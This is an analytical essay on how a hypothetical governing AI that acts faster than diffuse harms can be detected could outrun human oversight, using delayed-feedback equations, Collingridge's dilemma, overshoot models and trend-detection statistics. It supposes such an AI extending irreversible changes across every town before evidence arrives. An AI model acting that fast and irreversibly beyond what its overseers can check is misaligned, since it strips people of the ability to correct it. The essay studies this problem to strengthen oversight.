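# Slow harms under a fast-acting governing AI, and the cost of detecting them late

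## What goes wrong when a governing AI acts faster than harm shows?

A governing AI is an AI system with authority to make and carry out government decisions, not only to advise on them. Because it drafts, decides and issues instructions at computer speed, such a system could rewrite a tax code or merge a thousand local offices within months. Many of the harms from such decisions take far longer to appear. A slow-accumulating harm is damage that is small per person and per month, spread over many people, and large only in total, such as a slight loss of skill or health that no individual notices and that is too small to show in annual statistics. By the time anyone can show that a change does such harm, the governing AI may have extended the change to the whole country and built later changes on top of it, so that it is stopped late and may be impossible to undo.

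A governing AI, which would for example choose a contractor and sign the contract itself, is still hypothetical. But in late 2026 an AI system can draft in minutes a text that would take an official days, and governments have begun to use that speed. US agencies already write regulations with AI but do not acknowledge it for any particular rule, according to an abstract by the law professor Bridget Dooling in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). This already makes harm harder to detect, because nobody can compare the effects of AI-drafted rules with those of other rules without knowing which are which. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions taken this way, as SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) notes, and Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking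 raises new transparency questions*, describes mounting concern that agencies will find their decisions harder to explain and defend. Albania has gone furthest in name, with a "virtual minister", Diella, who appeared in a video message in November to present a new model of public procurement, as reported in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). But the prime minister, Edi Rama, said that technology would support every step of that model while humans would still make the decisions, according to the government's Media and Information Agency in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

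### The town example

Suppose a governing AI takes over the decisions of town councils: budgets, building permits, bus timetables, road repairs. The benefits show within months. Permits arrive in days and the potholes disappear. Meanwhile the residents stop practising what running a town used to demand of them, such as chairing a quarrelsome meeting, reading a budget, or talking a neighbour out of a lawsuit. Call the sum of these skills civic ability, and let it fall by 0.5% a year. (These figures are inventions, for illustration only.)

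After one year the fall is far too small for an ordinary survey to detect. It reaches about 5% after ten years and about 10% after twenty, yet no one has suffered a wrong worth complaining about on any particular day. Residents who once sat on a council die or move away, and younger ones have never seen a council at work. If the AI then fails, or people come to dislike what it does, fixing the problem will take the skills that have faded.

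Such a loss is hard to manage for reasons beyond its small size. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, counts risks that depend strongly on how people and institutions respond to an innovation among the more difficult cases. The towns' loss depends entirely on that response, because the damage lies in what residents stop doing, even though every decision the AI makes may be sound. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues more broadly that harm from AI is often delayed, displaced and amplified by feedback, so regulators who sort AI systems into risk classes beforehand will tend to miss it. Paz argues from the general theory of complex systems, which is better evidence that such harms are possible than that they are common.

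### Four periods and their order

How badly this can go depends on four lengths of time.

| Period | What it covers | In the towns |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | From the decision until the change is in force everywhere | A few months |
| Time to entrench | From the change until going back is costly or impossible | Clerks find other work, towns sell their halls, new laws presuppose the AI |
| Time to detect | From the start of the harm until the evidence is strong enough to act on | Many years, at 0.5% a year |
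| Time to reverse | From detection until the harm has stopped and the earlier state is back | As long as it takes to teach people who have never run a council |

Entrenchment is the process by which a change becomes hard or impossible to reverse, and the reversal window is the time before that process is complete. The time to detect a harm is also called the detection delay. The time to reverse it begins with a reaction delay, which lasts from detection until the harmful action has stopped. Repair starts only after that.

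Suppose the AI takes time *A* to act, the change can be reversed only within a window *E* before it becomes entrenched, the harm takes time *D* to detect, and reversal takes time *R*. If the harm begins with the change, trying the change is fairly safe when *D* + *R* < *E*, because there is time to detect the harm and reverse the change before the window closes. The dangerous order is *A* < *E* < *D*, where the AI acts quickly and proof of harm arrives only after the window has closed. When *E* falls between *D* and *D* + *R*, the evidence arrives before the window closes, but there isn't enough time left to finish the reversal, even if everybody accepts the evidence.

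When a governing AI acts fast, slow harms become harder to detect before they are entrenched. A human government might spread a reform over twenty years, town after town. The towns still waiting would serve as a comparison group (people or places left unchanged), against which researchers could measure the effects. A governing AI that reforms every town in one spring leaves no such group. A high speed of change (how much of society the AI alters per year) also brings entrenchment forward, because everyone else adapts sooner to the new arrangement. Even without entrenchment, an AI that makes one decision a month, with a detection delay of ten years, will make 120 decisions before anyone learns how the first one turned out.

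### Two feedback loops

Feedback means using the result of an action to decide on the next one. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heater on or off. This works because the reading is current. If the reading were an hour old, the heater would keep warming a room that was already hot enough. Overshoot means going past the intended or safe level because the signal to stop arrived late. It gets worse with a longer delay and with a higher gain. Gain is how strongly a controller responds, per unit of time, to a given measured error.

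A governing AI sits inside two such loops. In the self-correction loop, the AI measures the effects of its decisions and adjusts them. In the oversight loop, people measure those effects and adjust the AI by changing its instructions, narrowing its authority or switching it off. A slow harm shows up late in both loops. An AI informed of the delay could lower its own gain, acting more gently until results came in, without anyone's vote. People can correct the AI only after researchers have a finding and others believe it, argue about it and pass a law. In the towns, the civic ability needed to do this has been shrinking in the meantime, so the reaction delay grows along with the harm.

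Success in the fast feedback loop can also weaken the slow one. The AI receives figures on permits and repairs every week, so it tunes those services well. Residents who see good services then have less reason to ask for studies of anything else, such as civic ability, which may be measured only once in several years, if at all.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the core of this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), long before anyone could build a governing AI. He argued against the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and that people can therefore interfere with it or change its policy whenever they like. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from their own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them.

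The argument applies even to machines that are faster than people but no cleverer. Wiener allowed that people may eventually understand any machine they make. But the machine can finish its task before they do, and then human criticism may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

Wiener then pointed out that power over a machine, including the power to switch it off, is of little use without the information that tells people when to use it. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because the brain does not receive signals about the body's position. A public that has full legal authority over a governing AI, but no timely measure of what the AI is doing to it, is in much the same state.

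His other illustration is a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The surplus bottles are the overshoot, and they accumulate even though nothing in the factory has broken down and the owner could have stopped the line on any day of those six months.

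Wiener attributed the danger to a difference in time scales, and added that the same trouble arises whichever of two coupled controllers is faster. Quicker overseers would improve oversight, but the AI would still be a fast controller acting on a slow process, so it would still be correcting itself using outdated information.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written a famous checkers program of this kind, replied in *Science* that September. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine has a will and said that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He was no less critical two decades later. In draft comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's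 "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", called the fears largely unjustified, and complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings.

Samuel was right to put the responsibility on people, but his reply does not address the bottle factory. The factory has no will and makes exactly what its owner told it to make, yet the owner goes bankrupt because the news came late. Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions even allow for this problem, since a rule can generate aims that its author would have rejected on seeing the results. His 1981 verdict rests on computers that mostly stored and processed information for people who then made the decisions. Their record is little evidence about Wiener's worst case, a machine that acts so fast and irrevocably that nobody has the data to intervene before it finishes.

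### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, restated the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harm, people must know about it and be able to change the technology. According to Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, these two conditions seldom hold together. People can change a technology early on, when they know too little to justify doing so, but by the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car, whose design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone knows about these problems, but change is hard because so much else depends on the car. Collingridge thought technologies become entrenched in this way, because changing one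 means changing many others.

A governing AI would make the dilemma worse. The car spread over decades, and people learned about some of its effects along the way. A governing AI could shorten the early period, when changes are still easy to make, to months. The effects would take just as long to show, because civic ability would still fall by only 0.5% a year.

Collingridge had little faith in better prediction. He advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage while it lasts, and fixing it takes little time or money. He also recommended keeping options open. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he warned against large units with long lead times and specialised infrastructure, and preferred low fixed costs where the price of a remedy is unknown. For the towns,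 this might mean giving the AI control of a few bus timetables before all the budgets, and keeping the clerks employed.

All this costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and Croy presses the point. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, so nobody could have said which kind of car was the most correctable or how much it was worth spending on correctability. The mistakes might turn out to be trivial, or an urgent problem might justify a less flexible course. Croy concludes that the advice can't be followed without at least some prediction, and settles for the weaker rule that some of the alternatives under development should always be correctable. The objection has force in the towns, where the loss can be discovered quickly only if somebody thought to measure civic ability before the handover.

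Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, call the dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long a fallacy, because governments can revise their rules as they learn. They concede that institutions tend to favour stability over revision. Their answer works as long as decisions can still be reversed, which a fast governing AI puts in doubt. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* raises a similar concern that Collingridge's own remedy may come too late.

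### Why good intentions are not enough

An AI with good values would presumably slow down if it suspected a harm. But good intentions do not shorten the detection delay, even for someone trying to benefit himself, like the owner of the bottle factory.

A small error in the AI's values makes things worse. Suppose the governing AI gives proper weight to the residents' health, income, safety and satisfaction, but values their ability to run their own affairs only as a means to those ends. Since the AI runs the towns better than the councils did, residents no longer need that ability to achieve those ends, and the self-correction loop has no error to correct when it declines. Even perfect, instant measurement would not help, because the AI could record the 0.5% decline every year, treat it like the decline of handwriting, and honestly report that things were going well. Wiener anticipated this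 too. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts a 1949 essay, never printed by the New York Times, in which he predicted that machines would do what people ask and not what they ought to ask.

Residents can make a real choice about giving up self-government only while they could still go back to it, and a town where nobody remembers a council is poorly placed to judge what it gave up. The AI may have made no error, since residents might well decide after thinking about it that sitting on a council is a chore a machine may as well take over. Most people have lost the ability to shoe a horse and are none the worse for it. But if the AI has misjudged the value of self-government, only the oversight loop can catch the mistake, and that loop depends on residents' civic ability.

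## Why does fast action on late information overshoot?

A governing AI could value civic ability for its own sake, measure it and work to restore it, and still make things worse because its measurements are out of date. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), like Wiener, treats timely information as a condition of real control. How timely the information must be depends on how strongly the controller acts, as a short equation shows.

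### The simplest late loop

Let *x* be the error, here the shortfall between the civic ability that residents want and the ability they have. To close it, the AI makes residents serve on practice councils, and it demands more service the larger the measured shortfall. If the measurements were current, the shortfall would follow

*x*′(*t*) = −*k* *x*(*t*)

where *x*′ is the rate at which the shortfall changes and *k* is the gain. With a gain of 0.1 a year, the AI closes the shortfall at a yearly rate of 10% of whatever it measures. The shortfall shrinks smoothly towards zero and never passes it, however high the gain, so there is no reason to be gentle.

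Now let the measurements arrive *T* years late:

*x*′(*t*) = −*k* *x*(*t* − *T*)

The AI follows the same rule as before, but applies it to the shortfall of *T* years ago. The resulting equation is one of the simplest with a delay. *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (Ohira and Ohira, 2022) summarises what mathematicians know about it. The main results take only a few steps to derive.

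If we measure time in delays instead of years, so that *s* = *t*/*T*, the equation becomes *y*′(*s*) = −*kT* *y*(*s* − 1), where *y* is the same shortfall on the new clock. Gain and delay appear only as a product, so a loop with a gain of 0.1 a year and a delay of ten years behaves exactly like one with a gain of 1 a year and a delay of one year, except that everything takes ten times as long.

Next, look for solutions of the form e^(*λt*), which grow or shrink at a steady rate *λ*. Substituting this into the equation gives *λ* = −*k* e^(−*λT*), or, with *z* = *λT*,

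*z* e^*z* = −*kT*

If some real number *z* satisfies this, the shortfall can die away without oscillating. But *z* e^*z* is never less than −1/e, its value at *z* = −1, so a real solution exists only when *kT* is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Above that, every solution is complex and the shortfall oscillates, becoming a surplus and then a shortfall again.

The swings fade as long as every solution has a negative real part, and stop fading when a solution *z* becomes purely imaginary. Substituting *z* = i*θ* splits the equation into *θ* cos *θ* = 0 and *θ* sin *θ* = *kT*. The smallest positive *kT* that satisfies both is π/2, or about 1.57, and the swings grow when *kT* exceeds it.

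With a ten-year delay, the two limits are gains of about 0.037 and 0.157 a year. The table tracks a shortfall that had been 100 for at least a decade before the AI began to correct it. Negative numbers mean residents have had more council training than they wanted.

| Gain per year | *kT* | What happens to the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 70 after ten years, about 45 after twenty, 28 after thirty; it never passes zero |
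| 0.1 | 1 | Zero after ten years, −50 after twenty, back up to 24 around year 43; the swings fade |
| 0.2 | 2 | Zero after five years, −150 after fifteen, 208 around year 34; the swings grow |

For the first decade, a gain of 0.1 looks like the best policy, because it closes the shortfall completely by year 10. But the newest survey available in year 10 describes year 0, when the shortfall was 100, so the AI is still adding council service at full strength. The survey that shows a shortfall of zero doesn't arrive until year 20, and by then the residents are 50 points past the target.

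In *Control Theory Tutorial*, Frank (2018) plots the same equation with a gain of 5. A delay of 0.25 produces swings that settle, but a delay of 0.33 destabilises the loop. Gain times delay is 1.25 in the first case and 1.65 in the second, on either side of the stability limit of 1.57.

The faster a government acts, the more recent its data must be. A government that closes 3% of a shortfall per year can use ten-year-old data without overshooting. An AI with a gain of 0.5 a year would need data no more than about nine months old to avoid overshoot, and no more than about three years old to avoid growing swings. Engineers call the extra delay a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable its delay margin. In a worked example from the course notes *Delay and delay margin*, multiplying the gain by ten cuts that margin from about 3.5 seconds to 0.3.

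The highest gain that avoids overshoot also gives the fastest long-run recovery, but even then the remaining shortfall shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per delay, which here is a decade. A stronger correction brings the shortfall to zero sooner, but then overshoots and takes longer to settle. Under this rule, an AI that could rewrite every town's procedures in an afternoon would still need decades to repair civic ability properly, because acting faster doesn't make the survey data more recent.

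### How a correction becomes a push the wrong way

A controller opposes the error in its latest reading. If that reading is old, this is the right response only while the present error has the same sign. Once the shortfall has turned into a surplus, the old surveys still show a shortfall, so the AI keeps adding hours of council service and makes the surplus larger. Until the surveys show the surplus, the same rules that produced negative feedback, which opposes an error, produce positive feedback, which enlarges it.

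The length of the swings explains why the limit is at *kT* = π/2. At that value, as Ohira and Ohira note, one full swing takes four delays, or 40 years in the towns, so the data are always a quarter of a swing old. The AI pushes the right way half the time and the wrong way the other half, and the two cancel, so the swings neither grow nor fade. A higher gain shortens the swings, but the data are still ten years old, which is now more than a quarter of a swing, so the wrong pushes outweigh the right ones.

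A 40-year swing is also hard to recognise. Few officials serve long enough to see a whole one, so each generation would see what looked like a steady trend with its own causes and might well respond by raising the gain.

The oversight loop, in which people correct the AI, has the same weakness. A public that learns of a harm ten years late and strips the AI of all its powers within months may be undoing an arrangement that the AI had already repaired. Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics, warned more generally in *Counterintuitive behavior of social systems* (1971) that corrective programmes would keep disappointing people until people understood social systems much better.

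### Change that goes only one way

The delayed equation assumes that the AI can push in both directions with equal ease, but many changes in government are harder to undo than to make. A town that has sold its hall and lost its clerks does not get them back when the surveys improve. A simpler calculation fits such cases better, because it assumes only that the AI keeps making changes until something stops it.

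*Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 2004) compares this situation to driving with a fogged windscreen. The driver relies on a passenger to report that the traffic light has turned red, and the short delay carries the car past the light. The distance the car travels after the light changes is its speed multiplied by the delay before braking, plus its braking distance.

For a governing AI, let *v* be the speed of change, *D* the detection delay, and *r* the reaction delay. Let the AI pass the safe level at time zero, and let the harm begin then. The evidence is strong enough at time *D*, and the AI stops at time *D* + *r*. Until then it carries on at speed *v*. Adding *U* for whatever is already under way when the stop comes, the excess is

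excess = *v* (*D* + *r*) + *U*

Suppose a country has 10,000 towns and could safely hand 2,000 of them to the AI, because the others would keep enough practised people to teach the rest. The AI converts 500 towns a year. If it takes ten years after the safe level is reached to detect the harm, and two more to argue about it and pass a new law, the AI will convert 500 × 12 = 6,000 towns too many. If another 300 towns have already dismissed their clerks in preparation, the excess is 6,300.

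Halving the speed to 250 towns a year reduces the first term to 3,000, and so does halving the total delay to six years. In this respect, slower change and a shorter total delay are perfect substitutes. Halving only the detection delay leaves 500 × 7 = 3,500, because a better survey does not shorten the parliament's part of the delay.

The equivalence has a limit, because a country can run out of towns. An AI that converts all 10,000 in three months is working at a rate of 40,000 a year, and the excess is the 8,000 towns beyond the safe level. Modest reductions in the AI's speed or in the delay would not shrink that excess. At 800 towns a year, a fiftieth of its original speed, the AI would still convert every town before the stop came. Slowing down reduces the excess only below about 670 towns a year. With the AI at full speed, the total delay would have to fall from twelve years to below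 about ten weeks.

The number of converted towns also doesn't show how long ago each was converted. If each converted town loses 0.5% of its civic ability per year, the 6,000 excess towns have lost 3% on average by the time the AI stops, equivalent to the entire civic ability of 180 towns. Halving the speed would reduce this to 90 towns, while halving the delay would reduce it to 45, because half as many towns would have been losing ability for half as long. When harm builds up over time, earlier information therefore helps more than slower change, provided that the speed is already low enough for either to matter.

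The last term, *U*, can be large. The Netherlands restricted the soil disinfectant DCP and finally banned it in 1990. *Limits to Growth* cites a 1991 calculation that a long-lived contaminant in DCP would keep seeping down, and that its concentration in groundwater would not peak until 2020. In the towns, the equivalent is the children who have grown up without ever seeing a council at work. When the AI stops, they are still decades away from the age at which their towns would have needed them.

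*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "control lag" for cases where the interval between consequential changes to AI systems is shorter than the time needed to assess each change and respond to it. The paper adds three caveats: existing restrictions may already cover a change, developers can hold a change back until a response is ready, and the size of the changes matters as well as their frequency. Multiplying speed by delay accounts for size, because a hundred small changes and one large one can amount to the same *v*, but it cannot account for the other two caveats. A government that holds each change back until it has assessed the last one has no excess to calculate, but it gives up most of the AI's speed.

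### Stocks, flows and collapse

The discussion so far has assumed that the safe level stays fixed when the AI exceeds it. System dynamics, which Forrester developed to model businesses, cities and eventually the world, deals with the worse case, in which exceeding the safe level lowers it.

The method divides a system into stocks and flows. A stock is an accumulated amount, like the water in a bathtub, and a flow is the rate at which it fills or drains. Civic ability is a stock that is filled by practice and drained by forgetting, death and moving away. Suppose that before the AI took over, 2.5% of the stock drained away each year and practice replaced all of it. If the stock now falls by 0.5% a year, practice must be replacing only 2%. The inflow dropped by a fifth immediately, even though the stock has barely changed.

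This is one reason societies overshoot. A large stock lets people use more than is replaced for years, just as savings let a household spend more than it earns. *Limits to Growth* concludes that a society will overshoot if it bases its decisions on how much of a stock is left and ignores how fast the stock refills. Anyone worried about the towns should therefore first count how many residents chaired a meeting this year, and then test how many still can.

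The book names three causes of overshoot, which it calls necessary and sufficient: rapid change, a limit that the change cannot safely cross, and a delay or mistake in perceiving the limit and responding to it. What follows an overshoot depends on whether the limit survives. New England several times built more sawmills than its forests could supply. Each time, mills closed, the trees grew back over decades, and the overbuilding started again. This is overshoot and oscillation, the same pattern as in the delayed equation. When too many animals graze grassland down to the roots, the bare soil can blow away, leaving less soil to support grass, and the loss of grass exposes more soil. This erosion loop continues after the original mistake, and the result is overshoot and collapse.

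Collapse therefore requires growth, late signals, and a limit that overuse erodes. Meadows, Randers and Meadows invite critics to challenge these assumptions, which is worth doing for the towns.

The assumption that signals arrive late is the firmest of the four, because nobody has a quick test for a loss of 0.5% a year. It is also plausible that the limit erodes. People learn to run a council from those who have done it, so each loss of experienced residents makes the next generation harder to train, and the share of government that a country can safely hand over shrinks as it hands over more. Growth depends on political choice. An AI with good weekly figures on permits and potholes will attract calls to extend it, but a parliament can stop at 200 towns. The weakest assumption is that a limit exists at all, since there would be none to overshoot if people could lose the ability to govern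 their towns as harmlessly as they lost the ability to shoe horses.

World3, the computer model behind *Limits to Growth*, combines the four conditions on a global scale. It tracks stocks such as population, industrial capital, farmland and persistent pollution, and most of its scenarios end in overshoot and collapse. In the reference scenario, industrial growth reverses a few decades into this century, and population peaks around 2030. In *A Synopsis*, Meadows, Randers and Meadows write that critics most often said the model underestimated technology and markets. They answer that World3 already includes several technical advances and lets markets allocate investment almost without delay, yet still tends to collapse, partly because each fix uses capital, energy and labour.

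That answer is fair about the model but weaker as evidence about the world. When the modellers removed all physical limits, World3 produced 30 times the industrial output of 2000 by 2080. They presented this as a lesson that a computer works out the consequences of assumptions without showing whether the assumptions are true. They disclaim precise dates and numbers and trust only the general pattern. That caution is wise, because the synopsis expected world oil production to peak, probably within a decade, and ten years later output was higher. World3 is good support for the claim that growth, delay and an erodible limit lead to collapse when they occur together, but it can't show whether they occur together under a governing AI.

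### Are societies like thermostats?

The delayed equation leaves out a great deal by assuming one controller, one measured quantity, a perfectly proportional response and no noise in the data. It also lets the swings grow forever, which could not happen in a real society. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) presents a nonlinear model of a late-reacting institution in which the same limit of π/2 holds, but the swings beyond it stay bounded.

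In the equation, the error stays constant if the controller does nothing. Real errors may shrink on their own, which makes delay less dangerous. *Delay and delay margin* includes a system that no amount of delay can destabilise, because the feedback is weak compared with the system's own tendency to settle. If residents started reviving their councils unprompted, a mild, late correction from the AI would do little harm. In other systems, errors grow when left alone, so a slow response is also dangerous.

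The single fixed delay is unrealistic too, since some evidence arrives after a year and some after thirty. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, considers delays that follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long. To avoid overshoot, the gain times the average delay must then stay below 0.25 instead of 0.37, so an average delay of ten years requires a gain below 0.025 a year. But with this distribution, the swings always die out eventually. Whether swings can grow at all can therefore depend on how the delays are distributed, and nobody knows the distribution for civic ability.

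A more basic objection to the thermostat comparison is that people, unlike a room, anticipate rules, evade them, argue about the target and sometimes change it. Paz argues that those subject to AI regulation learn and reorganise, often moving a risk elsewhere without removing it, and that a small rule can have a large effect while a large one has hardly any. If so, there may be no stable gain to measure. Meadows, Randers and Meadows concede that the world economy is inherently unpredictable because people can observe, learn and change their goals.

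This objection defeats any attempt to regulate a governing AI by the numbers in the equation, because no official will ever be able to establish that a country's gain is 0.15 and therefore barely tolerable. It is much weaker against the one-way calculation, which contains no thermostat. That calculation assumes only that the AI keeps changing things until someone stops it, and that people don't stop it before they have evidence. Learning doesn't remove the delay, because people learn from effects they can notice, and a harm that accumulates slowly produces few of those. Adaptation can even lengthen the delay. Residents who get used to a town without a council stop complaining about its absence, and complaints are one of the few early signals the overseers have.

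People could still avoid the overshoot by acting on suspicion, before the evidence is in. Drivers slow down in fog before they hit something, and engineers build controllers that act on a prediction of the present error instead of an old measurement. But this works only if someone suspects the right problem. The towns' residents might spend those years worrying about corruption in the AI's contracts, find none, and take that as a reason to let the AI act faster.

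## How long does a diffuse harm take to show in the data?

Statisticians can calculate roughly how many years of data it takes to distinguish a harm from chance, so a detection delay of ten years need not be a guess. The calculation depends on how fast an indicator worsens, how much it normally fluctuates and how long those fluctuations last. For the towns, the answer can easily be more than twenty years.

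### A steady decline

Suppose a national index of civic ability comes out every month. It falls along a straight line, but it also bobs up and down for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI, such as an election or a hard winter. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, gave a formula for the number of years *n* that an analyst needs to detect such a fall. They had ozone and ultraviolet radiation in mind, but the formula works for any monthly series of this kind:

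*n* = [(3.3 *s*/*w*) × √((1 + *p*)/(1 − *p*))]^(2/3)

Here *w* is the trend per year, and *s* is the noise, meaning the standard deviation of the monthly readings around the trend line. *p* is the correlation between one month's deviation from that line and the next month's. It is 0 if a bad month doesn't help predict the next, and close to 1 if bad spells last a long time.

The 3.3 is how many standard errors from zero the true slope must be for an analyst to have a 90% chance of detecting the trend (the standard error is the typical size of the mistake in an estimate). By convention, an analyst reports a trend when the estimated slope is more than two standard errors from zero. When there is no trend, this rule gives a false alarm about one time in twenty. If the true slope were exactly two standard errors, the estimate would fall short half the time. Raising the chance of detection to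 90% takes a true slope about 1.3 standard errors larger.

The square root accounts for correlation between one month and the next, which can produce runs of bad months that look like a decline. A correlation of 0.5 has the same effect as multiplying the noise by 1.7.

The standard error of the slope estimate is proportional to 1/*n*^(3/2), because a longer record contains more readings and also gives the decline more time to accumulate. Solving for *n* gives the power of 2/3. Halving the noise therefore shortens the wait by only 37%, and a decline five times as slow takes about three times as long to detect.

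These are some of the waits that Weatherhead and colleagues calculated, in years:

| Noise | 5% per decade, correlation 0 | 5% per decade, correlation 0.5 | 1% per decade, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| 2% | 5.6 | 7.9 | 23.4 |
| 4% | 8.9 | 12.6 | 37.2 |
| 10% | 16.3 | 23.4 | 68.7 |

Civic ability in the towns falls by 0.5% a year. Suppose the AI takes over every town at once, analysts watch only the national average, and the index has monthly noise of 10% with a correlation of 0.5 between successive months. The analysts will then need 23.4 years of data to detect the decline, and by that time residents will have lost nearly 12% of their civic ability. The noise figure is an assumption, since nobody has run such an index, but it is plausible. Weatherhead and colleagues found about that much monthly noise in ultraviolet readings from American stations.

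The analysts could report a decline earlier by accepting weaker evidence. If they reported one as soon as the estimated slope was one standard error below zero, they would have an even chance of catching this decline after 10.6 years. But they would also wrongly report a decline for about one harmless reform in six.

Even the estimate of the wait is uncertain, because a short record doesn't give a reliable estimate of the correlation. For one ozone station, two years of data gave an expected wait of 13.6 years, with a plausible range of 9 to 20 years.

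Similar waits occur in real wildlife data. White (2019), in *Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends*, examined 822 animal populations, most of them birds, each with at least 35 years of counts. White took every possible shorter stretch of each record and found the length at which 80% of the stretches showed a significant trend. That length averaged 15.9 years. About 72% of the populations needed at least ten years of monitoring, and 30.7% needed at least twenty. White also reports that 11 years of counts would have been enough to establish the recovery of the eastern North Pacific gray whale, but the decision to take it off the endangered list came eight years later. The formula does not include this reaction delay.

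The formula also assumes that the measurement method stays the same. A new questionnaire can shift all later readings up or down. If this happens halfway through, the analyst has to estimate the jump as well as the slope, and the wait grows by roughly half, to about 35 years in the towns. Ignoring the jump is worse, because it can create a false trend. Ultraviolet readings at Albuquerque seemed to be falling by 0.85% a year until Weatherhead and colleagues allowed for a sudden drop in 1986. The estimate then became a rise of 0.10% a year, too small to distinguish from zero. An AI that keeps reorganising the towns would regularly cause such jumps by changing what their offices record.

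### A sudden small worsening

Some harms arrive in one step. Suppose the governing AI closes the front desks at town offices, and the average number of people who fail to get a benefit they are owed rises from 1,000 a month to 1,050. The monthly count normally varies by about 100 either way, so the rise will not stand out in any single month.

The standard tool for this problem is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) describes the method. The watcher keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each month's figure raises the score if it is closer to what the harm would produce than to normal, and lowers it otherwise. If the normal figure is 1,000 and the harm would raise it to 1,050, the dividing line is 1,025. The score can't fall below zero, so a long run of good months can't build up a negative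 score that would delay detection of a new harm. The watcher raises the alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold.

Let *x* be the month's excess over the normal figure, *m* the rise that the watcher wants to catch, and *s* the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and the months are independent, the score changes each month by

(*m*/*s*²)(*x* − *m*/2)

This is the logarithm of how much likelier the month's figure is with the harm than without it. Before the harm, *x* averages zero and the score tends to drift down. Afterwards *x* averages *m*, and the score climbs by an average of

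*c* = *m*²/(2*s*²)

a month. Statisticians call *c* the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how far the new data differ from the old. It depends on the square of the shift, so a harm one fifth as strong gives the score one twenty-fifth of the climb.

The threshold has to be high enough that chance rarely carries the score over it. Chance crossings become exponentially rarer as the threshold rises, so an average time *g* between false alarms requires a threshold of about log(*g*), using the natural logarithm. The delay is then the height to climb divided by the speed of climbing:

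delay ≈ log(*g*)/*c*

Wang and Xie show that, in the limit of very large *g*, this is also a lower bound on the average delay of any procedure with the same *g*. Under a slightly different definition of delay, CUSUM is exactly optimal. A governing AI given only the same monthly figures therefore could not reliably detect the harm sooner, however intelligent it was.

With monthly data and one false alarm per century, *g* is 1,200 and log(*g*) is about 7.1. The formula gives 57 months for a shift of half the noise (the rise to 1,050). It gives 118 years for a shift of a tenth of the noise, which can't be right because the procedure raises a false alarm about once a century even when nothing has happened.

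The trouble is the phrase "very large". The bound holds when *g* grows without limit and the shift stays the same size, and 1,200 months is not large enough for so faint a shift. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, set out exact formulas for continuous monitoring, with *h* as the threshold and *m* in units of the noise:

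*g* = (2/*m*²)(e^*h* − *h* − 1)

delay = (2/*m*²)(e^(−*h*) + *h* − 1)

Solving the formula for *g* gives the threshold, which goes into the formula for the delay. For a harm half the size of the noise, the delay is about 32 months. For a harm a tenth the size of the noise, it is 266 months, or 22 years, because the threshold can be as low as 2.2 and ordinary noise helps the score reach it. The simple bound therefore overstates the wait for faint harms by a factor of five here, but a generation of people would still miss out on benefits during those 22 years.

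Looking at a chart would not reveal a diffuse harm. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) plots a simulated series that shifts by a tenth of the noise halfway through, and the eye can't see the change. A detection method closely related to CUSUM took about 500 readings to detect it in that run. At one reading a month, detection would take more than 40 years.

### The price of fewer false alarms

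A watcher can always shorten the delay by lowering the threshold. The exact formulas give the price:

| Average time between false alarms | Delay for a shift of half the noise | Delay for a shift of a tenth of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 months | 5 years |
| 100 years | 32 months | 22 years |
| 1,000 years | 51 months | 53 years |

Accepting one false alarm a decade lets a government catch a faint harm in five years, but it has to watch many indicators. If it tracks 1,200 and each gives one false alarm per century, a false alarm arrives every month on average, and somebody has to investigate it while the AI's reforms either stop or continue. Overseers soon learn to ignore the alarms. To reduce the total to one a year, the government must set each indicator to give one false alarm per 1,200 years, and a shift one-tenth the size of the noise then takes about 56 years to detect.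 Watching more indicators makes it more likely that one covers the real harm, but it also slows detection on all of them.

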